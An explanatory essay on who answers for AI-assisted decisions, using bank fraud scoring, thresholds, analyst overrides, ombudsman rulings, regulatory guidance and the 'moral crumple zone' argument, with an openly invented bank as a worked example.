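# Who answers for an AI decision: the model's role, the human override and the division of fault

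## How a fraud score becomes a decision about a payment

Organisations use machine-learning models in decisions about individual people, such as which payments to stop, which insurance claims to investigate and which loan applications to refuse. The model usually produces a number or a recommendation, which software turns into an action. In some cases an employee can change the action before it takes effect. If the result is wrong, those who contributed to it include the company that built the model, the organisation that uses it, the manager who set the rules for its use and the employee who looked at the case. Accountability for an AI decision concerns which of them must explain the result, correct it and pay for it.

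Bank fraud checks are a good place to study the problem because they are common and customers' complaints about them leave a public record. The research firm Javelin surveyed 5,000 consumers in October 2025 and found that 20% had had a card payment declined for suspected fraud in the previous twelve months, according to American Banker's *Payment fraud continues to vex consumers and banks*. A decline results from a chain of choices that different people made at different times, although it looks like a single decision to the customer.

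### From payment data to complaint

The decision starts with data about the payment: the amount, the time, the device, the customer's past payments and whatever the bank knows about the recipient. On Pix, the Brazilian central bank's instant-payment system, the sending bank can see the age of the receiving account, its recent activity and any fraud markers from other institutions (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, *PixSim*, 2026).

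The model turns these data into a score between 0 and 1 that ranks payments by how likely they are to be fraudulent. The model's developer trained it on past payments labelled "fraud" or "not fraud". The developer may be a team inside the bank or may work for a provider, the organisation that builds or sells the model. The bank is the deployer, because it uses the model in its own decisions. Neither the developer nor the bank fully controls the labels. According to the practitioner article *Designing fraud-prevention systems that keep analysts in the loop* (2026), a bank usually learns that a payment was fraudulent when a customer complains or an investigation confirms it. A fraud that nobody reports stays in the training data as a legitimate payment.

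A score affects a payment only after someone chooses a threshold, the score at which the treatment of a payment changes. The same article puts this choice in a separate policy layer between score and action, and lists omitting that layer as a common design error. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, uses two thresholds, λ_L and λ_H. The system approves a payment whose score is at or below λ_L, blocks one whose score is at or above λ_H, and sends everything in between to an analyst. In Deng's scheme, the bank's risk owners set limits on each kind of error, and a fraud-operations manager compares possible thresholds with those limits and with the analysts' capacity. The model plays no part in choosing the thresholds, and whoever approves them is responsible for them.

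A payment between the two thresholds becomes an alert. The system holds it, and a reviewer (in a bank, a fraud analyst) examines it, perhaps phones the customer, and then releases or refuses it. A manager decides how many analysts work and when, which affects how many alerts are handled in time. In the Pix simulator that Zeimarani and colleagues built, analysts have 30 minutes by day and 60 at night to deal with an alert, after which the payment goes through. Under one fixed rule, 52% of the simulated alerts ran out of time. When the researchers moved the same staff hours to the times when alerts arrive, without changing the model or the thresholds, the figure fell to 2%.

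The process ends with the payment's outcome and sometimes a complaint. *DRN-5849948*, a decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service, the British body that settles disputes between customers and financial firms, describes one such case. On 20 November 2024 a NatWest customer tried to move about £14,000 to her own account at another firm. The bank's automated system stopped the transfer because it matched trends in high-value scams. The customer waited in a phone queue, hung up, called again, and waited for a midday call that never came. NatWest then put her through to an automated line that asked for her 16-digit card number, although she is visually impaired. Eventually an employee questioned her about the transfer and released it the same day. She complained to the bank and then to the ombudsman service, where an investigator and then an ombudsman examined the case.

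### An invented bank

Public figures covering the whole chain from fraud score to payment decision are hard to find. *FiFAR* (Alves, 2023) found no public dataset for studying how a model and fraud analysts share the work, and introduced a synthetic one with 50 simulated analysts. The bank used as an example from here on is therefore invented, as are all its figures.

The bank handles 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its software declines the 500 payments with a fraud score of 0.95 or above, 400 of which are fraudulent. It holds another 2,000 payments, with scores from 0.80 to just under 0.95, for review, and 300 of these are fraudulent. The remaining 997,500 payments go through, including 300 fraudulent ones. Twenty analysts each review 100 held payments in an eight-hour day, which gives them 4.8 minutes per payment. They block 240 of the 300 fraudulent payments they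 review and release the other 60. They also block 170 of the 1,700 legitimate payments and release the other 1,530.

| What happened to the payment | Payments | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Missed frauds | Wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software declined it (0.95 or above) | 500 | 400 | 100 | – | 100 |
| Analyst blocked it | 410 | 240 | 170 | – | 170 |
| Analyst released it | 1,590 | 60 | 1,530 | 60 | – |
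| Software let it pass (below 0.80) | 997,500 | 300 | 997,200 | 300 | – |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 | 360 | 270 |

No person saw 300 of the 360 frauds the bank misses or 100 of the 270 payments it wrongly blocks, so 400 of the 630 errors happened without any reviewer. Human capacity is limited, so by design a model screens every payment and people judge only those it flags. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) treats this arrangement as common in practice. If the threshold owner lowered the threshold from 0.80 far enough to double the alerts, the same twenty analysts would have only 2.4 minutes for each.

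The example's fraud rate, one payment in a thousand, is high. On Pix in 2025, customers contested 0.030% of payments as fraudulent and the banks accepted these claims for 0.0056% of payments, according to Zeimarani and colleagues, though these figures leave out unreported fraud. The example's scores are also not probabilities. Only 15% of the payments scored between 0.80 and 0.95 are fraudulent, so an analyst who read a score of 0.85 as "85% likely to be fraud" would block far too many payments.

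The table also includes information a real bank would not have on the day. Deng measures automatic decisions by two error rates. The first is the share of fraud among approved payments, which at the invented bank is 300 out of 997,500, or 0.03%. The second is the share of legitimate payments among blocked ones, which is 100 out of 500, or 20%. A bank that tolerated at most 10% on the second measure should not decline payments automatically at 0.95. But it can only estimate these rates from old cases, because the labels arrive late. Deng proves that without some assumption about how fraud changes over time, no procedure can guarantee today's error rate. The proof describes two situations with identical records so far, where today's automatic decisions are all right in one and all wrong in the other.

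Deng's remedy is to have people check a random sample of the automatic decisions and to assume a limit on how fast the error rates can drift. The same analysts would have to do these checks. At the invented bank, randomly checking just 1% of the payments that passed would mean 9,975 extra reviews, about five times what the team can do in a day, and would find about three frauds. Checking all 500 automatic declines would take five more analysts and would find the 100 wrongful ones if the analysts made no mistakes. Without such checks, wrongful blocks are harder to discover than missed frauds, because a blocked payment leaves no victim to report a fraud and no proof that the payment was legitimate.

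### Holding a payment is already a decision

The 1,530 legitimate payments that analysts held and then released appear in neither error column, although their senders had to wait. Even before a decision on the payment, a hold limits what customers can do with their money, sometimes considerably. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5883420*, the Royal Bank of Scotland put a fraud block on a customer's debit card while she was abroad on 30 August 2025, and she got it removed only on 5 September, after she had come home. In the meantime she borrowed from friends and strangers. Scoop's *Fraud Check Delays Well Worth The Inconvenience, Says Banking Ombudsman* reports that a customer in New Zealand wanted to send $500,000 to buy gold, but his bank refused while it checked for a scam. He later said that the exchange rate had moved and the gold had cost him more.

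Releasing a payment is also a decision. In a case that went to the Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman, a customer first complained that NatWest had held her payment for a fraud check. The bank spoke to her and released it on 9 April 2025. Five days later she found that the person she had paid a deposit to had let the property to someone else. She complained again, this time because the bank would not refund her.

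In Britain, banks must normally credit a payment by the end of the next business day. Under the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), a bank may take up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. The fact that a payment is unusual is a reason to enquire further, but does not by itself meet that test. An automated assessment can count towards the grounds, together with the circumstances of the particular payment. The bank must normally tell the payer about the delay and the reason for it, and must execute the payment as soon as it has established that it should.

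### Cause, fault, accountability and liability

"Responsible" is a loose word for a bad outcome, because it covers four things that can come apart.

A person or organisation that contributes to a harm is a cause of it, but is at fault only if it failed to meet a standard that applied. NatWest's system and staff caused the delay to the £14,000 transfer, as did whoever had set the rule that the payment triggered. The ombudsman found nothing wrong with NatWest's block or with the questions its employee asked. He did find fault with the missed call and with sending a visually impaired customer to the automated line, and he judged £250 fair compensation for the poor service. In the RBS case, the ombudsman also found the block reasonable but faulted the bank for not calling the customer back, and set compensation for that failure at £200 in total.

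Whoever is accountable for a result must explain it and respond to it, even if they did nothing wrong. NatWest, as a bank, had to account for the whole episode, including the block, and the ombudsman did not ask the individual employee to answer for it. In its guidance, the FCA supports this accountability in practice by expecting banks to record the grounds for each delay, how long it lasted and whether the payment went through.

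Liability is a legal duty to pay or provide another remedy. It often follows fault but can exist without it. A British bank that uses the longer delay owes its customer any interest and charges that result directly, such as another company's late-payment fee, even though the law permitted the delay. It does not owe her the profit on an investment she could not make in time. Loss can also occur without liability. For example, the New Zealand ombudsman scheme did not uphold the gold buyer's complaint about the delay.

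An analyst at the invented bank may follow its procedure in full and still release one of the 60 missed frauds. The analyst has then helped cause the loss but may not be at fault. A manager who halved the team without changing the thresholds may be at fault for the same loss, even if the manager never saw the payment.

### Three degrees of human involvement

How much a person could have done about a result depends on their role in the process. A person may have to approve each case before anything happens. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare this person to a gate and reserve the common phrase "human in the loop" for this arrangement. Alternatively, the system may act by itself while a person watches and can stop or change the action in time. Baum and Laux compare this person to a switch and describe them as "on the loop". A person may also review only totals, through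 daily logs or weekly figures. They can then change how the bank treats next week's payments, but they cannot help the customer whose payment it stopped on Monday.

An analyst's role depends on the default action, which is what happens to a held payment if nobody acts in time. If the payment waits until an analyst clears it, the analyst approves each case. If it goes through after an hour unless someone refuses it, as in the Pix simulator at night, the analyst has only a veto and may be too busy to use it in time. A written statement of who decides what therefore has to name the default action.

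For the other 998,000 payments a day, or 99.8%, the invented bank oversees the totals at most. It could still truthfully advertise that it has humans in the loop. *Humanwashing* (2026) objects to such language because placing a human in, on or next to a loop tells the reader little about who controls or oversees anything. The objection is fair, and it also applies to the 2,000 alerts. Baum and Laux do not count a person who clicks "approve" without real judgement as an overseer, even if no payment could move without the click. In their sense, an overseer is prepared for the task and able to intervene. Experiments are needed to determine whether a reviewer with 4.8 minutes per alert and a high score on the screen can meet that standard.

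Baum and Laux also recognise control exercised in advance, by people who set a system's operating limits and revise them after seeing how it behaves. The threshold owner has this kind of control. Without a different model or random checks, only a lower threshold would have sent any of the 300 unseen frauds to an analyst.

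## Writing down what the model decides and who can overrule it

Few companies seem to have decided in advance who answers for each part of such a process. Researchers at the Wharton School asked more than 1,000 business leaders who is responsible when an AI system makes a "consequential" error, according to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* (October 2026). About a quarter named the employee using the system, another quarter named that employee's manager, and a similar share named the company's risk team. Around 10% blamed the vendor, and about as many were unsure.

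The question was part of a yearly study by Wharton Human-AI Research and the market research firm GBK Collective, published on 13 October as Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026). The full sample of 1,416 people at US companies included entry- and mid-level employees, according to Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026).

The question itself may explain the even split as much as the managers' views do. A serious error can start with an employee's careless instruction, a manager's decision to let the system act unchecked or a defect in the vendor's model, and it would be reasonable to blame a different party in each case. But many companies may have no answer for any of these cases. Jeremy Korst, who co-led the study, told Bloomberg that when he asks senior leaders who is accountable, their most common reply is that they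 have never thought about it, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a Vietnamese summary of the Bloomberg story. Human approval is already widespread, but it has not settled who is accountable. The same summary reports that 48% of the managers let AI do work only if a person approves it first, another 35% use it for suggestions or drafts, and only 17% let it act autonomously, with monitoring or spot checks.

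In a case from the Entrepreneur article, an employee at a large US retailer used AI to automate customer emails but made an error in the instructions. In less than six hours, over 18,000 customers received messages that wrongly announced a refund or a cancelled order. To divide the fault, the retailer would need to know who allowed the system to send messages without review, who was watching the volume and who could have stopped it.

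Before a system starts, an organisation can set an accountability boundary, which is a written statement of what the model decides, what people decide, who can overrule whom and who answers for each part. "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running," Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make told the trade publication ITPro in *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*. Naming someone is a start, but it is of little use until the organisation has also described what that person controls.

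### What the model decides

The boundary first defines which cases the model covers. The invented bank's model scores the million payments a day that customers send from their accounts. It does not score card purchases or loan applications, and nobody may reuse its scores for them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, reported in *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) that its examiners had seen banks apply scoring models to products, applicants and regions the models were not developed for, without checking whether they worked there.

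The bank then describes the model's output in words an analyst can use. It could write that the score only ranks payments, and that about 15 in 100 payments held for review turn out to be fraudulent. "A score between 0 and 1" is not enough, because analysts may read it as a probability. The bank should also name the model version, because the same score may mean something different after an update.

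The bank needs to write down what action follows each possible output, including no output at all. Its software declines, holds or passes a payment depending on the score, but the model will sometimes fail to return a score in time. If no manager has decided how to handle payments without a score, that decision was made by whoever wrote the software, perhaps without noticing.

The actions depend on the thresholds, so the boundary names who owns them and how far that person may move them. At the invented bank, the chief risk officer caps the errors and the head of fraud operations chooses thresholds within the caps, much as in Deng's scheme. These jobs are best kept apart because a head of fraud operations whose bonus depended on fraud losses would gain from automatically declining more payments, even though this would harm customers making legitimate ones.

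Any default action will hurt someone. Suppose that on a busy day the analysts fail to reach 100 alerts, and that these resemble the rest. If the bank releases all the payments, about 15 will be fraudulent, and if it cancels them all, it will stop about 85 legitimate ones. The invented bank cancels them because a customer whose payment is cancelled still has the money and can try again, whereas the bank may never recover money from a fraudster. A bank whose customers mostly make urgent payments might reasonably release them instead. Either way, the head of fraud operations, who plans the shifts, should answer for the expired alerts, because the analysts never opened them.

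The effect on the customer includes what the bank tells her and how she can reach someone. NatWest's automated line asked a visually impaired customer for her 16-digit card number. The bank might have found this problem by writing down how a customer who cannot read her card gets through, but an entry such as "the customer phones the fraud line" would not have revealed it.

Finally, the bank lists the model's known limits, with figures, the date of the estimate and any gaps in its own knowledge. American bank regulators give some help with this in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which they issued jointly in April 2026. They recognise that a bank may urgently need a model before it has finished validating it, and recommend that it then tell the people concerned about the limitations and consider restricting the model's use. They also note that a bank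 may not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology. If the invented bank does not know which past payments its provider used for training, that gap is also a limit worth recording.

### How a person can overrule it

The override path sets out the steps, authority, information and time a person needs to replace the outcome that the model's output would have produced. The statement "Analysts can override the model" leaves most of this unspecified, including whether an analyst may reopen one of the 500 payments that the software declined or only decide on those it held. The bank therefore has to state who may override the model and in which direction.

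It also has to state what the reviewer can see. An analyst who sees only the score and the amount has few grounds for disagreeing with the model's output. The analyst can find information that the model did not have if they can also see the age of the recipient's account and the customer's past payments, and are allowed to phone the customer.

The twenty analysts have 9,600 working minutes a day between them, which limits how many customers they can phone. If they spent three minutes on each of the 2,000 alerts, they would have 3,600 minutes left, enough for ten-minute calls on 360 alerts, or 18%. A bank that promises "analysts contact the customer where necessary" should know whether it has enough staff to phone customers in more than 18% of cases.

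Overriding the model can also mean more work and more personal risk for the reviewer. Suppose the bank made analysts write a paragraph for every release but let them refuse a payment with one click. Refusing would be quicker, and it would also be safer for the analyst, because a missed fraud is likely to be traced back to them, while a wrongful refusal often goes unnoticed. Analysts could drift towards refusing every doubtful payment without anyone having told them to. The bank can reduce this pressure by asking for the same short reason for releases and refusals, and by not penalising an analyst who followed the procedure and still released a fraud.

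The recorded reason should be specific enough to test later. "Customer confirmed by phone that she knows the recipient" is more useful than "Looked fine" because the bank can count how many of the payments released for that reason were fraudulent. If many were, fraudsters may be coaching customers on what to say.

The customer's appeal comes last. It matters most for automatic declines, because no person has looked at those payments and a complaint may be the first sign that one was legitimate. The bank should state who decides the appeal, how quickly, and whether that person took part in the original decision.

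### Four overrides that belong to different people

People use "override" for actions that differ greatly in reach. Releasing a held payment, for example, is the analyst's job and affects one customer at a time. The invented bank's analysts do it 1,590 times a day.

Blocking a payment that the model did not flag is difficult because the analysts see only held payments. They cannot stop the 300 frauds that score below 0.80, so somebody outside the review team has to notice them, such as a phone-line employee whose caller has just realised that she paid a fraudster. That employee needs the power to stop the payment at once, without passing the request to another team. Even then, in an instant-payment system the money may already have gone.

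Moving a threshold affects thousands of future payments at once, and at the invented bank only the head of fraud operations can do it. If she ended automatic declines, those 500 payments would join the alerts, and the analysts would have 3.8 minutes for each case instead of 4.8. An analyst who notices that today's scores look wrong cannot move the threshold but can release payments one by one and report the problem, so the bank also needs a way to get such reports to the head of fraud operations quickly.

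The person who can switch the model off needs to be available at any hour, since a faulty update may arrive on a Sunday night. Switching it off is practical only if the bank has a fallback ready, such as the previous version of the model or a set of fixed rules. If the bank instead let every payment through without a score, all 1,000 daily frauds would pass unless something else stopped them. If it held every payment, a single day's payments would keep the twenty analysts busy for 500 working days.

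These differences affect who is at fault when something goes wrong. If only the head of fraud operations could change a threshold, an analyst cannot fairly be blamed for leaving it as it was. A bank that writes "a human can always override the model" has not told its analysts, its customers or an ombudsman which of these powers it means, or who holds it.

### A full statement for the invented bank

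The table below sets out the whole statement. The bank bought its model from a provider. A real bank would add people's names to the job titles.

| Field | Entry | Who answers for it inside the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Cases covered | Payments that customers send from their accounts, about 1,000,000 a day. Card purchases and loan applications are outside. | Head of payments |
| Model's output | A score from 0 to 1 from version 4 of the provider's model. It ranks payments by how likely they are to be fraudulent. It is not a probability. | Head of model validation |
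| Action for each output | 0.95 or above: the software declines the payment. From 0.80 to just under 0.95: it holds the payment for an analyst. Below 0.80: it lets the payment pass. No score within two seconds: fixed rules decide. | Head of fraud operations |
| Thresholds | The head of fraud operations sets them. Legitimate payments may make up at most 25% of automatic declines, and frauds at most 0.05% of payments that pass automatically. | Head of fraud operations for the thresholds, chief risk officer for the limits |
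| Default action | The bank cancels a held payment if no analyst has decided by the end of the next business day. | Head of fraud operations |
| Effect on the customer | The money stays in the account. The bank sends a message within five minutes, with a reason and a direct line to an employee. Customers can also reply in the app or go to a branch. | Head of customer service |
| Known limits | By last quarter's estimate, 300 of 1,000 daily frauds score below 0.80, and 100 of 500 automatic declines are legitimate payments. Unreported frauds are missing from these figures. The provider has not disclosed its training data. | Head of model validation |
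| Who may override, and in which direction | Analysts may release or refuse any held payment. Phone staff may stop any payment that has not yet left. Only an appeals officer may reverse an automatic decline. | Head of fraud operations |
| Information | Analysts see the score, the payment, the age of the recipient's account and a year of the customer's payments. They may phone the customer. | Head of fraud operations |
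| Time | At most 100 alerts per analyst in an eight-hour day, an average of 4.8 minutes each. | Head of fraud operations |
| Cost to the analyst | One line of explanation for either decision. No penalty for a missed fraud if the analyst followed the procedure. | Head of fraud operations |
| Recorded reason | A category and one specific fact from the case. | The analyst who decided |
| Appeal | The customer may challenge any decline, refusal or cancellation. An appeals officer who did not take part decides within one business day. | Head of complaints |
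| Switching the model off | The duty incident manager may do so at any hour. Version 3 takes over. | Chief risk officer |

The same bank might instead describe the software on its website as "an AI tool that helps analysts spot fraud". That description fits the 2,000 payments that analysts review, but not the 500 that the software declines by itself. Those 500 include 400 of the 640 frauds that the bank stops each day, and analysts block the other 240. A customer whose payment is declined also can't learn from the description whom to ask for a new decision.

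Describing AI as an employee rather than a tool can affect whom people blame, even if nobody's authority has changed. Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* reports on a Boston University study that compared the two descriptions. Among managers whose organisations had institutionalised AI agents, the "employee" description lowered the share of accountability they assigned to the manager by about 9 percentage points and raised the AI system's share by about 8.

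The right-hand column of the table is only meant to tell the bank's own staff who must explain and correct each part. The customer's complaint is still against the bank, and an ombudsman or a court need not accept the bank's division of the work, so the bank could not escape a claim by writing the provider's name in every row. The statement does help an outsider see which standard applied to whom at the time. For example, if the head of fraud operations gave each analyst 200 alerts on the day of a missed fraud, she broke the bank's own rule.

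### What the official texts ask for

American bank regulators recommend parts of such a statement in their 2026 guidance, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation advise banks to state a model's purpose clearly at the start of development and to identify the individuals responsible for each key activity, from development to monitoring. They favour clear roles with "well-defined accountability", including where interests conflict. They also recommend "effective challenge", meaning that independent experts criticise the model and have enough standing in the organisation to get it changed.

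The guidance does not bind banks. The regulators state that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of the law or to unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it does not cover generative AI or AI agents.

It is also unclear whether the regulators' definition of a model covers the thresholds. They define a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into estimates, and they exclude simple rule-based processes without a statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The fraud score clearly comes from a model, but a bank could argue that "decline at 0.95" is just a rule. The better reading is that the threshold matters too, because the regulators include decisions based on a model's output in model risk. Even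 so, a bank that documents its model carefully may write little about the step that turns a score into a refusal.

The OCC (2026) announced on 17 April that it was withdrawing several older texts that the new guidance replaced, including its general guidance of 2011 and its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. In the 1997 bulletin, the OCC listed "excessive overrides" among the problems its examiners had found, as an example of inconsistent use of scoring models, and told bank managers to review how overrides performed. The word "override" does not appear in the 2026 guidance. The nearest terms, "overlay" and "adjustment", refer to corrections to a model or its output, not to an employee's decision to reverse one case. A bank could follow the new guidance without counting how often its analysts overrule the model or how often they are right to do so.

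The advice to review performance was the more useful half of the old text. A high number of overrides may be a bad sign in lending, where staff are supposed to apply a cut-off consistently. At the invented bank, analysts release 80% of the payments that the model's score put on hold, which is no cause for alarm because most alerts are false and perfect analysts would release 85%. The bank learns more from the outcomes, which show that 3.8% of the released payments were fraudulent and 41% of the refused ones were legitimate. These analysts release slightly too few payments, and a manager who tried to reduce "excessive overrides" would make that worse.

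The European Union's AI Act has explicit rules on overrides, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output when other evidence should have led to a different choice. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in a particular case, and to stop the system. The provider can build oversight measures into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

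Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses a high-risk system, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious enough risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the system makes or helps to make decisions about people in one of the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, the deployer must tell those people that it is using the system.

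Together, the two articles cover much of the override path by requiring someone with authority to reverse a single outcome and a way to stop the system. But they set no minimum time per case and do not require the deployer to name the owner of a threshold or choose a default action. A bank could give a well-trained analyst full authority and 20 seconds per alert, but would then have to argue that the analyst's oversight was effective.

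The EU has postponed these duties for the systems listed in Annex III from August 2026 to December 2027, and the invented bank's model would probably be exempt even then. Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or give them a credit score, except those that detect financial fraud. The exception depends on the system's purpose, which gives the bank another reason to state which cases its model covers. If a loan officer started using the fraud scores to judge applicants, the bank could be operating a high-risk system. Even with the exception, the bank would have duties under data-protection law, where it can matter whether a person was meaningfully involved in a decision.

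For fraud alerts, then, a bank would have to write most of the statement on its own initiative.

### Checking the statement against the logs

A bank could fill in every field without changing how it works. The head of fraud operations might sign the document once a year while analysts clear each alert in half a minute. This is a serious objection because a neat document may persuade an auditor or ombudsman that a person was in control when nobody was.

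The best answer is to write entries that someone could show to be false if they were wrong. Payment systems routinely record a great deal, and an auditor can check much of the invented bank's statement against those records.

| Field | Record to check | A finding that would contradict the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Action for each output | Score and outcome of every payment | A payment scored 0.97 that went through without an appeal |
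| Thresholds | Change history of the software's settings | A change by someone other than the head of fraud operations |
| Default action | Times at which alerts arrived and closed | A held payment that the software released at the deadline |
| Who may override, and in which direction | Releases and refusals by each employee | An analyst who reversed an automatic decline |
| Time | Interval between opening an alert and deciding | An analyst who closed 180 alerts in a day |
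| Recorded reason | Text of the explanations | The same sentence on nearly every release |
| Appeal | Dates of request and reply, and who decided | An appeals officer who had refused the payment the first time |
| Switching the model off | Reports of practice runs | Version 3 failing to take over when somebody tried it |

Some checks also show whether reviewers are exercising any judgement. About 85 of every 100 held payments are legitimate, so an analyst who refuses all 100 in a day, or releases every held payment for weeks, is not judging them individually, whatever reasons the analyst records.

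Other fields are much harder to check. The logs show how long an alert stayed open on a screen, but not whether the analyst was reading it. The bank can look up its formal targets and penalties, but informal pressure, such as a team leader's visible annoyance when someone releases a doubtful payment, leaves no record. The known limits need fresh evidence, because the logs don't show which automatic declines were wrongful. One analyst could review a random 50 of the 500 daily declines in half a working day and would find about ten wrongful ones, if the analyst judged every case correctly. Over a month, these reviews would show fairly clearly whether the bank was keeping within its 25% limit.

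Someone other than the head of fraud operations has to do this checking, because she answers for half of the fields. SR 26-2 describes a suitable role for a bank's internal auditors, who assess whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether it carries out its policies, without repeating the developers' or validators' work. At the invented bank, an auditor could start with the history of the thresholds. If the head of fraud operations has never changed one without the sales director's consent, the statement names the wrong owner.

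## The view that the person who can override the model answers for the result

One common view is that the person who could have stopped a wrong decision should answer for it. Some companies already work this way. Amazon has reportedly said that its junior and mid-level software engineers need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. Under this view, the analysts at the invented bank would answer for the 60 frauds they release and the 170 legitimate payments they refuse each day, or about three frauds and eight or nine wrongful refusals per analyst.

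### The case for holding the reviewer responsible

A well-known maxim from a 1979 IBM training manual is that "a computer must never make a management decision", because nobody can hold a computer accountable. Bonderud, in *AI decision-making*, an article on IBM's website, asks whether the maxim still holds. The premise about accountability does still hold, at least for a fraud model, because the model cannot pay compensation or be dismissed, and its explanations do not bind anyone.

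However, the maxim only shows that some person must answer, and gives no reason to choose the analyst over the manager who set the threshold. A better reason for holding the analyst responsible is that she had the last chance to prevent the harm. When a held payment reaches her, the developer and the manager have finished their part, and only she can check the facts of that payment and still stop it.

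She also has more reason to be careful if she knows she will have to explain her decision. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed, warns that when accountability is spread across a whole organisation, often no one is accountable. If every manager at the bank answered for every missed fraud, each could leave it to the others to find out what went wrong.

Lawyers already work under a personal duty of this kind, and American courts have applied it to AI. On 18 February, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 over a brief containing quotations and citations that the case law did not support. The judges found that she had used AI to draft most or all of the brief, had not checked it, and had not been forthcoming when asked about it.

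Good intentions are not a sufficient defence. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* describes a Tenth Circuit case in which ChatGPT had invented seven citations. The lawyer said she never meant to mislead anyone, but the court called her conduct reckless because she had not confirmed that the cases existed. A California appeal court held in July 2026 that lawyers cannot delegate this check, according to Daily Journal's *Another attorney sanctioned for failing to check AI-generated work* (2026).

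In a New York trademark case, a lawyer ran his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and 14 of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. The judge held that submitting cases he had not read would have been enough to break the rules. After he repeatedly filed false citations, she entered judgment against his client, and in October 2026 she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026).

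In medicine, traditional legal doctrine also places liability on the clinician, although the review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* adds that AI complicates this. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of radiologists expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving an AI system, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

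It is less clear that personal responsibility makes people careful. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin has collected 1,600 court documents with AI-invented or otherwise faulty content from 35 countries since April 2023, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). In a Louisiana case, a law clerk found invented quotations in a lawyer's draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot to correct them and then filed the brief without reviewing it. Sanctions have not stopped lawyers from filing such briefs, but nobody knows how many more they would have filed without sanctions.

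### When the nearest person absorbs the blame

The best-known objection to this view comes from Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), who argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people often blame the nearest human operator for the failure of a system that the operator barely controlled. She calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish agrees that it is reasonable to hold people accountable and not machines, but she objects that "human error" usually refers to the operator's errors and leaves out those of designers and managers.

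One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident and had chosen to keep the reactor running.

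In the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the automated system handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Elish points out that under American certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. A bank could place the fault on its analyst in much the same way by writing that its model only ranks payments and that the analyst always decides.

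The pattern appeared again in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported that Uber's software had misidentified the pedestrian and that automatic braking was off while the software was driving.

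These cases show that such blame occurs, but not how often, since Elish chose them to illustrate the idea. The operators also made mistakes, and she accepts that the Air France pilots should initially have had enough knowledge and time to recover. She also discusses an exception, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while its display indicated that no dose had been delivered. The public blamed the manufacturer rather than the technicians, partly because investigators had spent months on the causes before the story became widely known. Elish writes about public perceptions rather than legal liability, although she thinks perceptions can influence liability.

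### Authority, time and information

A defender of the reviewer's duty can accept all of this and reply that the duty holds only where the person had real control. This is a good reply, but it needs conditions for real control that someone can check. Elish's own comparison to Three Mile Island suggests some, since the operators there knew something was wrong but had too little information and authority to correct it.

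*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) applies two conditions that philosophers commonly set for moral responsibility to people who oversee AI. The person must have caused or contributed to the result, and must have understood the situation well enough. A reviewer would therefore need the authority to choose the other outcome, access to some fact that gave a reason to choose it, and enough time to find and use that fact while other cases were waiting.

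The lawyers who filed invented citations usually met all three conditions. They were free not to file the brief, and they could look up each case to find out for certain whether it existed. In legal work, time is the condition most likely to be missing, and its absence may affect the penalty. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) reports that a judge in a Delaware case found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two of them. The third lawyer had received the brief at the last minute, though he took responsibility for its errors.

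European regulators also consider whether the person has real authority over the system. The European Commission states in its draft guidelines that, under the EU's AI Act, a company cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a person who is unable to overturn its output (Bauer, 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*).

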